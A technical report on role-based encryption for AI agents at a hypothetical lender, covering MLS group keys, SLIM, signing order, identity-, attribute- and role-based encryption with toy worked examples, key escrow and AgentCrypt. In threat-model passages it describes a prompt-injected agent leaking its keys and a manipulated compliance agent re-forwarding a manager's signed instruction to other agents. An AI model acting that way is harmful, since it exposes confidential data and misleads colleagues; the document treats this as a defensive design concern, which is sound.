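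The fresh secret must still reach everyone except the removed member. Encrypting it separately for each remaining member would work, but the number of encryptions grows in proportion to the size of the group. MLS reduces that number with a tree of keys.

### How the key tree works

In a group of eight members, A to H, each member has its own key pair at a leaf of the tree. Each pair of neighbours also shares a key pair (AB, CD, EF and GH), each half of the group shares one (ABCD and EFGH), and all eight share one at the root. Everyone can see all the public keys, but a member has the private keys only for its own leaf and the nodes above it. C, for example, has the private keys for C, CD, ABCD and the root.

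Suppose A suspects that someone has stolen its keys. It must replace its own key pair and those of AB, ABCD and the root, because the thief may have all of them. A creates a new key pair for its leaf and picks a random secret $s_1$ for AB. It then derives the others with a one-way function $D$, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse:

$$s_2 = D(s_1), \qquad s_3 = D(s_2)$$

Each secret determines the new key pair of one node. A includes three ciphertexts in its Commit:

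| Secret | New key pair for | A encrypts it to | Members who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | AB | B's key | B |
| $s_2$ | ABCD | The CD key | C and D |
| $s_3$ | The root | The EFGH key | E, F, G and H |

B opens $s_1$ and derives $s_2$ and $s_3$. C and D open $s_2$ and derive $s_3$. E to H open $s_3$ and can't derive $s_1$ or $s_2$ from it, so they don't learn the keys of the other half. All eight can now compute the new epoch's secret.

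Doubling the group adds one level to the tree and one ciphertext to the Commit. In the good case, a Commit therefore requires $\log_2 N$ encryptions instead of $N-1$, or 10 instead of 1,023 for a group of 1,024.

Removing a member requires slightly more encryption. H has the private keys for GH, EFGH and the root, so when A removes H, the group must stop using all three. A's Commit creates a new root key, but A isn't below GH or EFGH and can't create new keys for them, so those nodes stay blank. Without an EFGH key, A has to encrypt $s_3$ once to EF and once to G, so the Commit contains four ciphertexts.

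A blank node gets a new key only when a member below it makes a Commit. If blanks accumulate, the tree loses its advantage. Soler, Dafonte and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Efficiency of the Messaging Layer Security protocol in Experimental Settings*, show that a Commit in an eight-member group needs three ciphertexts at best and seven at worst. They ran groups of up to 10,000 simulated clients, which were not AI agents. When the first member made every change, nearly all the shared nodes stayed blank and Commit size grew in proportion to group size. A system in which one administrator adds and removes all the agents would behave the same way. Soler, Dafonte and colleagues recommend that ordinary members also refresh their own keys occasionally.

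Computing time grew in proportion to the group's size even with a full tree, because every member has to check and store the whole tree. Processing a Commit took about 0.1 seconds at 10,000 members. With eight readers, the lender would notice neither overhead.

### Who may join an MLS group

*The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, 2025) warns that any member of an MLS group can add a new member or evict an existing one unless the application forbids it. At the lender, each underwriter's security wrapper should therefore reject a Commit that adds an agent that lacks an underwriter credential from the role authority. All the wrappers must apply the same rule, because if some accept a Commit that others reject, the group splits into two that can't read each other's messages.

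MLS relies on two outside services. A Delivery Service carries the messages. A dishonest one can block messages, but it can't add itself to a group or recover the group's keys. An Authentication Service confirms which public key belongs to which member, so a dishonest one can impersonate members. The lender's broker can be the Delivery Service. The role authority would be part of the Authentication Service and would be just as dangerous as in the other methods.

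The role authority can manage the group without being able to read its messages. MLS lets a group list outside parties that can send it signed proposals, for example to remove agent 14, but can't send or read ordinary messages. A member still has to make the Commit, so the wrappers need a rule that one of them does so promptly.

Two features of AI agents fit MLS badly. Their role credentials expire quickly, but in MLS an agent with an expired credential keeps working keys until another member removes it. Agents also restart often. Beurdouche and colleagues explain that a member that loses its stored keys has to rejoin as a new member, remove its old entry, and go without the messages it missed. An underwriter's wrapper would have to save its group keys securely across restarts, or the lender's queue would again hold reports that the restarted agent can't open.

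### SLIM: group encryption built for agents

Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM) applies MLS groups to AI agents and can carry messages for agent protocols such as A2A. Four Cisco engineers describe it in *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026), whose third revision is dated November 2, 2026. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual draft, so it is not a standard.

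SLIM's routing nodes forward messages between agents. Each group has a moderator that invites and removes the other participants. The moderator is also a participant, so it can read the group's messages. The lender's orchestrator must not read credit reports, so it can't moderate the group that receives them. It is easy to make the orchestrator the moderator by mistake, because orchestrators naturally start groups and the agent that starts a group usually becomes its moderator.

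MLS is optional in SLIM. If a group doesn't turn it on, only the connections between machines are encrypted, and the routing nodes can read the contents. Most message brokers always have this weakness. *An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) compares SLIM with MQTT, NATS, Kafka and other established systems, and notes that these mainly rely on transport encryption. The comparison comes from SLIM's designers, but the difference is real when MLS is on.

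According to the November specification, each message has a readable header with source and destination names and identity information, and session messages add session and message numbers. A routing node can therefore still record which agent wrote to which group. The overview goes too far when it describes routing nodes as seeing only a channel name and an encrypted blob.

A SLIM name has four parts: organisation, namespace, service and instance, as in lender/loans/underwriter/21. If a sender leaves out the last part, the network finds any available instance of lender/loans/underwriter, so the shorter name works as a role address for delivery. But the application chooses the first three parts itself. The last part comes from the agent's authenticated identity, though the specification warns that even this part is "not proof of identity" on its own. SLIM can check that an agent's verified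 identity matches its name, but the check is optional.

Even with the check on, the sender learns which instance answered but not whether anyone approved it as an underwriter, because "underwriter" in a SLIM name is only a role label. The moderator's wrapper should require a role credential before it invites an agent.

AGNTCY, the open-source project that develops SLIM, released version 1.0 with sample code. A developer turns on MLS with one setting and invites an agent by name with one call. The samples authenticate agents with a single shared secret and connect to a routing node on the same machine without TLS. This setup is reasonable for a first trial, but in production any program with the secret could register under an underwriter's name.

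### One report, two roles

Underwriters and compliance are the two roles that read the lender's credit reports. If the fetching tool uses role keys, with or without a gatekeeper, it encrypts the report once and wraps the content key twice, once for each role. MLS makes this harder because every message belongs to exactly one group.

With one group per role, the tool has to encrypt something for each group. To avoid encrypting a long report twice, it can encrypt the body once with a content key and send that key as a short message in each group.

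The alternative is an extra group for everyone who may read credit reports. The tool then encrypts each report once, but the lender has another membership list to maintain. When the lender dismisses agent 14 as an underwriter, it must remove the agent from both the underwriters' group and the credit-report group. If it forgets the credit-report group, agent 14 can still open every new report. Beurdouche and colleagues note that new keys in one group do not secure another, so a member recovering from a break-in must refresh its keys in each group separately.

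Five roles allow $2^5 - 1 - 5 = 26$ combinations of two or more, which could each need an extra group. The lender needs groups only for the combinations it uses, but each extra group adds work whenever an agent changes roles.

In either arrangement, the fetching tool has to join the groups, because MLS doesn't let outsiders send ordinary messages. As a member, it can read everything else sent to the group. This does no harm if the group carries only credit reports, since the tool fetched them, but it would matter if the underwriters also discussed applicants there. MLS lets members export a secret for use in other protocols. The underwriters could use it to derive a new role key pair in each epoch and publish the public key, so that outsiders could write to them without joining. The lender's engineers would have to design and test that addition themselves.

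| Method | What the tool needs | Encryption for one report | Who could open it besides the 8 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key wrapped for each holder | 8 agents' public keys | Body once, 8 wrapped keys | An impostor listed in the directory |
| Shared role keys | 2 role public keys | Body once, 2 wrapped keys | Anyone who copies a role key |
| Gatekeeper | 2 role public keys | Body once, 2 wrapped keys, then 1 re-wrapping per reader | An operator with both the role keys and the stored message |
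| One MLS group per role | Membership of 2 groups | Body once, content key sent in each group | The tool and any outside moderator |
| Extra MLS group | Membership of 1 group | Body once | The tool and any outside moderator |

The gatekeeper fits this lender best because the lender's reports wait in a queue, its agents restart, and its auditor needs a record of who opened what. MLS would suit a stable team of agents that exchange many messages and must keep them secret from every server, including the lender's own key server.

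### Sign first, then encrypt

Successful decryption doesn't show who wrote a message to a role, because anyone can look up the role's public key and encrypt to it. Encryption within a group doesn't show authorship either, because all the members can derive the same message keys and any of them could write in another's name. To prove authorship in either case, the sender has to sign the message with a key that no one else has.

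TrueWatch authenticates the sender without a signature by using a mode of the HPKE standard that mixes the sender's private key into the encryption. This works well between one server and one agent, but the authentication would fail with a shared role key. Anyone with the recipient's private key can create a message that appears to come from the sender, so any of the six underwriters could forge a report from the fetching tool and send it to the other five.

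Chadwick and colleagues require the sender to sign the message before encrypting it, so that the signature covers the readable text and stays valid when the gatekeeper re-wraps the message for a new reader. If the signature covered the encrypted message instead, re-wrapping would invalidate it. An intake agent could also replace the tool's signature on an encrypted report with its own and appear to be the author of a report it can't read.

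Signing first has a weakness of its own. Suppose a manager signs the instruction "release the hold on application 4417" and encrypts it to compliance. A manipulated compliance agent could decrypt it, leave the signature in place and encrypt it again to the underwriters. They would find a genuine signature from the manager on an instruction that the manager never sent them. The remedy is to sign the address along with the text. If $R$ is the list of roles the sender is writing to, $n$ a message number and $t$ the time, the sender computes

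$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{sender}}, (M, R, n, t)), \qquad C = \mathrm{Enc}(K, (M, R, n, t, \sigma))$$

and then wraps $K$ for each role in $R$. MLS follows the same principle. Each member's signature covers the group and the epoch as well as the message, and the sender encrypts the signature together with the contents.

The reader may also need proof of the sender's role. Chadwick and colleagues let the sender put a role certificate in the message before signing, as an alternative to the key server's role signature. The sender's program can then do all the encrypting, and the gatekeeper never handles the plain text. The reader has to look at the certificate to see which role the sender held. This is a drawback for office staff but hardly matters for agents, because the security wrapper can check the certificate automatically.

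The underwriter's wrapper should therefore verify the signature, confirm that $R$ includes underwriters, reject a message number it has already seen, and check that the sender's role may issue credit reports. The last check is easy to forget, but without it the wrapper would accept a credit report that an intake agent had invented and validly signed.

Because the signature is inside the encryption, the broker can't use it to filter out junk. An email standard that Chadwick and colleagues cite solves this with triple wrapping, in which the sender signs the message, encrypts it, then signs the encrypted result. The broker can check the outer signature and discard messages from unregistered senders before they reach an underwriter. The reader's wrapper still uses the inner signature to identify the report's author.

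## Encrypting to a role name or to a rule about roles

If the lender's fetching tool encrypts to a role's public key, it doesn't need a list of underwriters, but it needs an authentic copy of each role's key. Three families of encryption remove the need to look up these keys. In identity-based encryption (IBE), the role's name is the public key. In attribute-based encryption (ABE), the sender encrypts to a rule, such as "underwriters in the EU, or anyone in compliance". Role-based encryption (RBE) builds an organisation's role hierarchy into the keys, so that senior roles can read what junior roles can read.

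In all three, a key authority publishes one set of parameters for the whole lender and creates the decryption keys. The measurements below come from research on cloud storage and involved no AI agents.

### A role name as the public key

IBE has four algorithms:

1. Setup: the key authority picks a master secret and publishes the matching parameters. It does this once.
2. Extract: the key authority uses the master secret to turn a name, such as "lender/underwriter", into a decryption key.
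3. Encrypt: the sender encrypts using only the parameters and the name.
4. Decrypt: the reader opens the message with the key from Extract.

Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published the best-known construction in 2001. It works in a group, which here means a set of $q$ elements that anyone can multiply together, where $q$ is a large prime. Raising an element $g$ to a power $a$ is easy, but recovering $a$ from $g^a$ is infeasible. A bilinear map, or pairing, takes two elements of one group and returns an element of a second group, so that

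$$e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^{ab}$$

for all $a$ and $b$. The map must also be quick to compute, and $e(g,g)$ must not equal 1. A pairing lets someone multiply two hidden exponents without learning either. It works only once, because the result is in the second group and can't go back into the map.

To send a content key $K$ to a role, the parties compute the following, where $H_1$ hashes a name to a group element and $H_2$ hashes an element of the second group to a string of bits:

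| Algorithm | Computation |
|---|---|
| Setup | Pick a random $s$, keep it secret and publish $g$ and $P = g^s$ |
| Extract | $Q = H_1(\text{name})$, then $d = Q^s$ |
| Encrypt | Pick a random $r$, then send $U = g^r$ and $V = K \oplus H_2(e(Q, P)^r)$ |
| Decrypt | $K = V \oplus H_2(e(d, U))$ |

The symbol $\oplus$ combines two strings of bits so that applying the same string twice cancels out. Decryption therefore works if the reader and the sender feed the same value into $H_2$, and they do:

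$$
\begin{aligned}
e(d, U) &= e(Q^s, g^r) && \text{insert the definitions of } d \text{ and } U\\
&= e(Q, g)^{sr} && \text{move both exponents outside}\\
&= e(Q, g^s)^r && \text{move } s \text{ back inside}\\
&= e(Q, P)^r && \text{because } P = g^s
\end{aligned}
$$

With toy numbers, let $Q = g^5$, $s = 7$ and $r = 3$. The sender computes $e(g^5, g^7)^3 = e(g,g)^{105}$. The reader has $d = g^{35}$ and computes $e(g^{35}, g^3)$, which is also $e(g,g)^{105}$. The broker sees $g^5$, $g^7$ and $g^3$, but would need one of the exponents to compute the same value. Computing it without any of them is the bilinear Diffie-Hellman problem, and the scheme is secure as long as that problem is hard.

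The tool can encrypt to a role before any agent holds it. But any text is a valid public key, so if the tool encrypts to the misspelled role "lender/underwritter", it gets no error message and nobody can open the report. The tool should accept names only from a list that the role authority has signed.

### Why all six underwriters get the same key

The role's decryption key is

$$d = H_1(\text{"lender/underwriter"})^s$$

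This formula computes the key from only the role name and the master secret, so all six underwriters receive the same key. If a copy turns up on a stranger's server, nobody can tell from the copy which underwriter leaked it. The key authority's log doesn't identify the leaker either, because it lists all six as recipients.

With IBE to a role name, agents in the role therefore still share a private key, but the public key is more convenient. The lender could give each agent its own key by using longer names, such as "lender/underwriter/14", but the tool would then need the list of underwriters again. Adding a date to the name changes the key every day, but the agents still share it.

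Karthikeyan and colleagues use IBE in AgentCrypt. *A RBAC Model Based on Identity-Based Cryptosystem in Cloud Storage*, by Xu, Yu and colleagues, combines IBE with role-based access control for cloud storage.

*A Role-Based Encryption Scheme for Securing Outsourced Cloud Data* (Sultan, Varadharajan and colleagues, 2020) describes another cloud design, which avoids the shared key by converting ciphertexts. The data owner encrypts with IBE and stores conversion keys, made according to the role policy, next to the ciphertext. The storage provider uses these keys to convert the ciphertext for an authorised reader, a technique called proxy re-encryption. The provider never sees the content key, unlike the key server in Chadwick and colleagues' email design. But someone authorised to read the data has to create the conversion keys, which is extra work for the lender's fetching tool.

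### A rule about attributes

An attribute is a property that an authority has confirmed, such as "underwriter" or "region EU". *Short CCA-Secure Attribute-Based Encryption* describes ABE as functionally close to role-based access control and distinguishes two forms. In ciphertext-policy ABE, the message carries a rule and the reader's key carries attributes. Key-policy ABE puts the rule in the key and the attributes in the message.

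In ciphertext-policy ABE, the sender decides who may read each message, while in key-policy ABE, the key authority decides what each key may open, for example "credit reports AND year 2026". Ciphertext-policy ABE suits the lender's fetching tool better because the tool can determine who should read a report.

Suppose the lender now has underwriters in the EU and the US, and wants this rule for reports on EU customers:

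**(underwriter AND region EU) OR compliance**

The sender picks a secret number and splits it into shares that match the rule. Real schemes use numbers of about 256 bits, but here all arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. The sender picks the secret $s = 42$.
2. Either side of the OR is enough, so each side gets the whole secret. The share for compliance is 42.
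3. Both sides of the AND are necessary, so the sender splits 42 into two parts. It picks 77 at random for "underwriter" and gives "region EU" the rest: $42 - 77 = -35$, which is 66 modulo 101.
4. A reader with both attributes adds the shares: $77 + 66 = 143$, which is 42 modulo 101.

Someone who has only one of the AND's two shares learns nothing about the secret. If that share is 66, the secret could still be any number from 0 to 100, because the missing share could have any value.

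### Why two agents can't combine their keys

A US underwriter has the "underwriter" attribute and an EU intake agent has "region EU", but neither may read the report. If their keys revealed the shares, they could add 77 and 66 and open the report together.

ABE prevents this by putting a different random number $t$ into every agent's key. In a scheme that Brent Waters published in 2011, the key authority has two master secrets, $\alpha$ and $a$, and publishes $g^a$ and a group element $h_x$ for each attribute $x$. An agent's key contains

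$$D_0 = g^{\alpha + at}, \qquad L = g^t, \qquad D_x = h_x^t \text{ for each of its attributes}$$

The sender hides the content key by multiplying it by $e(g,g)^{\alpha s}$ and includes $g^s$ in the message. For each share $\lambda_x$, the sender picks a random $r_x$ and adds the pair $C_x = g^{a\lambda_x} h_x^{-r_x}$ and $R_x = g^{r_x}$.

A reader starts by computing

$$e(D_0, g^s) = e(g,g)^{\alpha s} \cdot e(g,g)^{ats}$$

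The left factor is the one that hides the content key, so the reader has to remove the right factor. It can rebuild that factor from the shares, because for each attribute in its key it can compute

$$e(C_x, L) \cdot e(R_x, D_x) = e(g,g)^{at\lambda_x}$$

The parts with $h_x$ cancel, leaving the share multiplied by the agent's own $t$. The exponents then have to add up to $42t$ (leaving out the constant $a$):

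| Who tries | Value of $t$ | Underwriter part | EU part | Sum | Needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One EU underwriter | 4 | $77 \times 4 = 5$ | $66 \times 4 = 62$ | 67 | $42 \times 4 = 67$ |
| US underwriter and EU intake agent | 3 and 5 | $77 \times 3 = 29$ | $66 \times 5 = 27$ | 56 | 25 or 8 |

The parts fit together only if they come from the same key. The two agents can't adjust their keys to match, because each knows $g^t$ but not $t$. This property is called collusion resistance. It covers only keys, so it doesn't restrict what an agent does with a report it has opened.

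Each EU underwriter has a different key, but a leaked key can't always be traced to its owner, because the owner can disguise it first. An agent can pick a number $\delta$ and multiply $D_0$ by $g^{a\delta}$, $L$ by $g^\delta$ and each $D_x$ by $h_x^\delta$. It can compute these factors from public values, and the resulting key still works, with $t + \delta$ in place of $t$. If the authority kept a record of the keys it issued, it can trace an unaltered copy, but tracing a disguised one requires a scheme designed for that.

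### What rules can't express and what they cost

Standard ABE rules can use AND, OR and "at least $k$ of these", but they can't use NOT. The lender can't write "underwriter AND NOT auditor", because an agent with both attributes could leave its auditor attribute out of the decryption calculation. The lender could instead create a positive attribute, "cleared of audit duties", but then the key authority would have to take it away from any agent that became an auditor.

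In most schemes the rule is also sent unencrypted, because the recipient has to know which shares to combine. The broker would learn that a message is for EU underwriters or compliance, slightly more than it learns from a plain role address.

The length of an ABE ciphertext usually grows with the number of attributes in the rule. *Attribute-Based Encryption Schemes with Constant-Size Ciphertexts* avoids this for threshold rules, which a key satisfies if it has at least a given number of the listed attributes. The reader's key still grows with the number of attributes it holds. The lender can turn its rule into a threshold by giving every compliance agent two attributes, "compliance 1" and "compliance 2", and requiring any two of "underwriter", "region EU", "compliance 1" and "compliance 2". This doesn't work for some rules, such as "(underwriter AND EU) OR (auditor AND US)". However many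 copies of each attribute are used, a threshold that admits both permitted pairs also admits either "underwriter" with "US" or "auditor" with "EU".

ABE can express roles, since a role is another attribute, but it has no built-in way to represent seniority. If senior underwriters should be able to read everything that underwriters can, either the key authority has to give them both attributes or the sender has to name both roles in every rule.

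### Role hierarchies

RBE builds the seniority of roles into the keys. *Trust Enhanced Cryptographic Role-Based Access Control for Secure Cloud Data Storage* (Zhou, Varadharajan and Hitchens, 2015) describes four kinds of parties. A system administrator sets up the parameters, issues credentials and maintains the hierarchy. Role managers decide who belongs to each role. Owners encrypt data to roles, and users decrypt it.

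Their example has four roles. R1 inherits from R2, which inherits from both R3 and R4. If an owner encrypts a message to R3, the members of R1, R2 and R3 can read it, but the members of R4 can't. The owner doesn't have to know that R1 and R2 exist.

The lender can use inheritance to address two roles at once. It creates a junior role called "credit-report reader", which no agent holds directly, and makes the underwriter and compliance roles inherit from it. The fetching tool encrypts each report once, to that role. The lender maintains only the lists of underwriters and compliance agents, whereas Messaging Layer Security required an extra group with its own membership list for the same result.

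An RBE hierarchy must reflect who may read what, which can differ from who gives instructions. Diagrams of agent systems usually put the orchestrator at the top, so if the lender copied one as its RBE hierarchy, the orchestrator could read every credit report.

### How a senior role opens a junior role's message

Zhu, Ahn and colleagues (2013), in *Role-Based Cryptosystem*, give every user a separate key and make the hierarchy work by adding exponents. Each role $k$ has a secret number $\tau_k$, and there is one extra number, $\tau_0$. The number for encrypting to role $i$ is

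$$\zeta_i = \tau_0 + \text{the sum of } \tau_k \text{ over all roles } k \text{ that may not read messages to } i$$

Consider four roles at the lender: reader (R), underwriter (U), compliance (C) and intake (I). Underwriters and compliance inherit from reader, and intake stands apart. This gives

$$\zeta_R = \tau_0 + \tau_I, \qquad \zeta_U = \tau_0 + \tau_R + \tau_C + \tau_I, \qquad \zeta_I = \tau_0 + \tau_R + \tau_U + \tau_C$$

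The pairing takes its two inputs from different groups, with generators $g_1$ and $g_2$. To encrypt a report to role R, the sender picks a random $r$, masks the content key with $e(g_1, g_2)^r$, and sends $g_2^r$ and $g_1^{r\zeta_R}$. The sender also adds a piece $g_1^{r\tau_k}$ for each role that may read the report (R, U and C).

An underwriter multiplies the parts it needs to get from $\zeta_R$ to its own number:

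$$g_1^{r\zeta_R} \cdot g_1^{r\tau_R} \cdot g_1^{r\tau_C} = g_1^{r\zeta_U}$$

An intake agent would need $g_1^{r\tau_I}$ to remove $\tau_I$ from the exponent. The sender left out $g_1^{r\tau_I}$ because intake agents aren't allowed to read the report.

The underwriter then uses its personal key. The key authority derives a number $x$ from the agent's identity and gives the agent

$$A = g_1^{x/(\zeta_U + x)}, \qquad B = g_2^{1/(\zeta_U + x)}$$

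and the agent computes

$$e(g_1^{r\zeta_U}, B) \cdot e(A, g_2^r) = e(g_1, g_2)^{r(\zeta_U + x)/(\zeta_U + x)} = e(g_1, g_2)^r$$

The personal number $x$ cancels out, so all six underwriters recover the same content key with six different keys.

Zhu and colleagues prove that no number of colluding users can construct another user's key or a key for a role none of them holds. The proof relies on the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is that nobody given $g, g^x, g^{x^2}$ and so on can find a number $c$ together with $g^{1/(x+c)}$. They also list tracing as an advantage of personal keys.

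An exact copy of a key can be traced, but a holder can disguise a decryption key here too. It picks a number $\beta$, multiplies $A$ by $g_1^{\beta\zeta_U}$ and divides $B$ by $g_2^\beta$. Both adjustments use public values and cancel during decryption, so the disguised key works as well as the original. Any underwriter's key could have produced the same disguised key, so it reveals nothing about who made it. This is still better than IBE for AI agents, because an agent that leaks its memory after a prompt injection will probably leak an exact copy, which can be traced.

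The same keys can produce role-based signatures, which are 320 bytes each. They prove that some underwriter signed a message but don't reveal which one, unless the authority traces it. This anonymity would be a disadvantage within the lender, because a loan approval should name agent 14, but it could be useful when the lender writes to a credit bureau that only needs to know that an underwriter made the request.

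### Three RBE schemes compared

*Achieving secure role-based access control on encrypted data in cloud storage* (Zhou, Varadharajan and Hitchens, 2013) presents a scheme that keeps the ciphertext and each user's key at a constant size. It stores encrypted files in a public cloud and information about the organisation's structure in a private one. Sultan and colleagues extended the scheme to let several organisations share data, then programmed all three schemes and timed them on a laptop and a workstation.

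| | Zhu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Sultan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext size | Grows with the number of roles that may read | Constant | Grows with the number of roles that may read |
| User's key | Constant size | Constant size | Constant size |
| Time to decrypt | About 3.6 ms | Grows with senior roles and with users in the role | About 4.6 ms within one organisation, 9.7 ms across two |
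| Organisations | One | One | Several |
| Trusted server needed | No | Yes | Yes |

Zhou and colleagues' claim that their system is efficient regardless of the complexity of the hierarchy and membership holds only for encryption, which takes four exponentiations however many roles can read the message. For decryption, Sultan and colleagues count one exponentiation on the reader's side for each senior role and each user in the role, plus five pairings. At 2.06 milliseconds per exponentiation on the laptop, decryption for a role with 1,000 users would take more than two seconds, although a server can do part of the work. For the lender's six underwriters, it would take about 20 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model needs to respond.

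Zhu and colleagues calculate that a ciphertext takes 340 bytes plus 40 for each role, or about 0.7 kilobytes for 10 roles and 40 kilobytes for 1,000. They compare this with the Windows Encrypting File System, which stores an entry for every user and reaches its limit at around 800 users per file. RBE is far more compact when each role has hundreds of members.

The lender has only eight readers. An ordinary wrapped key takes about 80 bytes with a modern elliptic curve, so eight of them take 640 bytes, while the three-piece RBE ciphertext for the reader role takes 460. Zhu and colleagues assume 80-bit security, so an attack takes about $2^{80}$ steps. New systems usually aim for 128 bits, which requires larger group elements and would shrink or eliminate this small saving. Sultan and colleagues' timings come from similarly small parameters, so they are also too low for a system built now.

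The schemes also differ in their security assumptions. Zhu and colleagues rely on a specialised variant of the Diffie-Hellman problem, which they adapted to their scheme, to keep messages secret. In *Generic constructions for role-based encryption*, Zhou, Varadharajan and Hitchens (2015) build RBE from identity-based broadcast encryption, which encrypts one message to a set of names, and show that the result is secure if the broadcast scheme is. A builder could therefore choose the broadcast scheme that cryptographers have studied most thoroughly.

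Sultan and colleagues assume that nobody can distinguish $e(g,g)^{ab/c}$ from a random value given $g^a$, $g^b$ and $g^c$. Their proof covers only attackers who name their target roles before seeing the public parameters, so its guarantee is weaker than one that also covers attackers who choose later. They also assume that administrators and role managers are fully trustworthy.

Neither their proof nor Zhu and colleagues' covers an attacker who sends altered ciphertexts and watches how the reader reacts. This gap matters more for AI agents than for people, because an agent may respond automatically to thousands of messages a day, giving the attacker thousands of clues. The lender should use a variant with chosen-ciphertext security, which covers such attacks, and its security wrapper should respond identically to every message that fails to decrypt.

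### Sharing between organisations

Suppose the lender wants to send a fraud warning to its own compliance agents and to the fraud team at a credit bureau. The bureau won't let the lender appoint members of its fraud team, and creating a joint organisation would raise the question of who runs it.

In Sultan and colleagues' scheme, each organisation keeps its own roles and administrator. The two administrators first exchange a long-term secret. The lender then combines the public keys of the two roles and encrypts the warning once. The lender's compliance agents decrypt it like any other message. When a bureau agent wants to read it, the lender's private server converts part of the ciphertext and the bureau's private server converts the agent's key. A public cloud server combines the converted parts and does most of the decryption without learning the content. The bureau agent then finishes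 the decryption with its private key.

Both private servers have to be running whenever an agent reads a message from the other organisation, which removes one of RBE's main advantages over a gatekeeper. For two organisations that exchange only a few kinds of message, it's simpler for the lender to wrap the content key separately for a role at each organisation and let the bureau manage its own role key.

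### The key authority can read everything

In IBE, the key authority has the master secret $s$, so it can compute the key $H_1(\text{name})^s$ for any role and read all messages sent to that role. It doesn't have to enrol an impostor, and nobody will notice if it computes the key on a machine that keeps no log. An ABE authority can likewise make itself a key with every attribute, and the administrator of an RBE system can create a user in the most senior role. Cryptographers call this power key escrow. Anyone who steals the master secret gains the same power and can also read old messages that the broker has stored.

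*Secure administration of cryptographic role-based access control for large-scale cloud storage systems* criticises RBE schemes for assuming one trusted administrator for all users and roles, which its abstract calls "not realistic in large-scale systems". It proposes a model in which cryptography ensures that only authorised administrative roles can carry out each task. This limits what a role's manager can do to other roles, but the manager can still admit an impostor to its own role.

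Zhou and colleagues suggest that data owners rate role managers on past behaviour, such as whether they admitted unqualified users. They start from a standard formula in which the expected chance that the next interaction will be good is $(p+1)/(p+n+2)$ after $p$ good and $n$ bad reports. With 18 good reports and no bad ones, this is 95%. One bad report lowers it only to about 90%, even though a single impostor among the underwriters could read every credit report. A rating may help an owner choose between organisations, but it changes too slowly to protect the data.

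### Splitting the master secret

A stronger remedy is to make sure that no single machine ever has the master secret. In IBE, two key servers can each pick their own secret, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and publish $g^{s_1}$ and $g^{s_2}$. Anyone can multiply these to get the public parameter for $s = s_1 + s_2$. An underwriter asks both servers for a partial key and multiplies the results:

$$Q^{s_1} \cdot Q^{s_2} = Q^{s_1 + s_2} = Q^s$$

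Neither server can compute $Q^s$ alone. However, if one of them fails, no agent can get a new key. To tolerate a failure, the lender can use three servers, any two of which are enough. In toy numbers modulo 101, let the secret be 42 and let server $i$ have the value of $42 + 35i$. The three servers then have 77, 11 and 46. The first two values give the secret as $2 \times 77 - 11 = 143$, which is 42. An underwriter can do the same calculation in the exponent, so it gets its key and neither server learns the secret:

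$$(Q^{77})^2 \cdot (Q^{11})^{-1} = Q^{143} = Q^{42}$$

The servers should generate the shares jointly, because a single machine that created 42 and split it could keep a copy. Each server must also check the agent's role credential itself, and a different administrator should run each one, for the same reasons as with the two halves of the gatekeeper.

### Several authorities

In multi-authority ABE, different authorities issue keys for different attributes. The lender's head office could issue keys for "underwriter" and its European branch keys for "region EU". The authorities have to put the same $t$ into an agent's keys without consulting each other, so many schemes derive it from the agent's identity. Two agents still can't combine their attributes, as long as every agent has a unique identity.

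The protection this gives depends on the rule. With "(underwriter AND region EU) OR compliance", head office and the European branch would have to collude to create a false EU underwriter. But whoever issues "compliance" keys can open every report encrypted under this rule alone. The lender should split that authority's master secret or require a second attribute for compliance.

A scheme called "multi-authority" may not solve the problem. Sultan and colleagues point out that several such schemes still require a trusted central authority, and that those with role hierarchies place a single root authority over all attributes. A buyer should ask whether any one party can create a key that satisfies the whole rule.

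### Letting agents make their own keys

Registration-based encryption, introduced in 2018, removes the master secret. Each agent generates its own key pair and registers the public key under its name. A service called a key curator compresses all the registered keys into short public parameters, which senders use as they would in IBE. The curator has no secret, so it can't decrypt anything, and anyone with the list of registrations can repeat its calculation and check the result. In later schemes, which extend the idea to ABE, an agent registers its public key together with its attributes, and a sender encrypts to a rule.

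The curator, or whoever instructs it, can still register an impostor as an underwriter. The registrations are public, so the lender's auditor can find the extra entry by comparing them with the signed role credentials. An ordinary key authority may leave no record that it gave an impostor a key.

Removing the master secret also changes who can read a message. With a key authority, an agent that becomes an underwriter today can get a key that opens yesterday's reports, and an agent that has left the role keeps its key unless the lender takes further steps. With $H_r(t)$ again standing for the holders of role $r$ at time $t$, the possible readers are

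$$\bigcup_{t \,\le\, t_{\text{read}}} H_r(t)$$

which means everyone who has held the role at any time before the reading. With registration, a message opens only for keys that were part of the public parameters when the sender encrypted it. An impostor who registers today therefore can't read yesterday's reports. But neither can an underwriter that restarted overnight and registered a new key, the same drawback as with a separately wrapped key for every holder. Registration suits agents that keep their private keys across restarts, for example in a hardware module.

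## The AgentCrypt system and what its tests showed

AgentCrypt applies identity-based encryption to AI agents and is so far the most direct implementation of role-based encryption for them. J.P. Morgan AI Research published it in December 2025, and Karthikeyan and colleagues last revised it on May 8, 2026. The nearest alternative is a proposal by Xiao and colleagues that uses attribute-based encryption (ABE). According to the survey *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025), the proposal lets a sender encrypt a prompt, answer or dataset to a rule such as "role = doctor AND clearance = high", and hides the rule.

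Karthikeyan and colleagues argue that a language model should never make a security decision. Even if a model protects a secret in 99 tests out of 100, an attacker can exploit the one way it failed. In AgentCrypt, ordinary code therefore decides who can read each piece of data and encrypts it, whatever the model writes.

The current version of AgentCrypt has three levels of protection, down from four in the version that Karthikeyan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. At Level 1, agents exchange plain text. At Level 2, an agent can fetch data without reading it. At Level 3, it can read the data and calculate with it.

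### Fetching data without reading it

At Level 2, every cell of the database has a text policy stating who may read the cell. This text is the IBE public key. In the test database of employees, everyone in the company may see names, titles, roles and departments. Only the employee may see their attendance record, and only the employee and the managers above them may see their pay.

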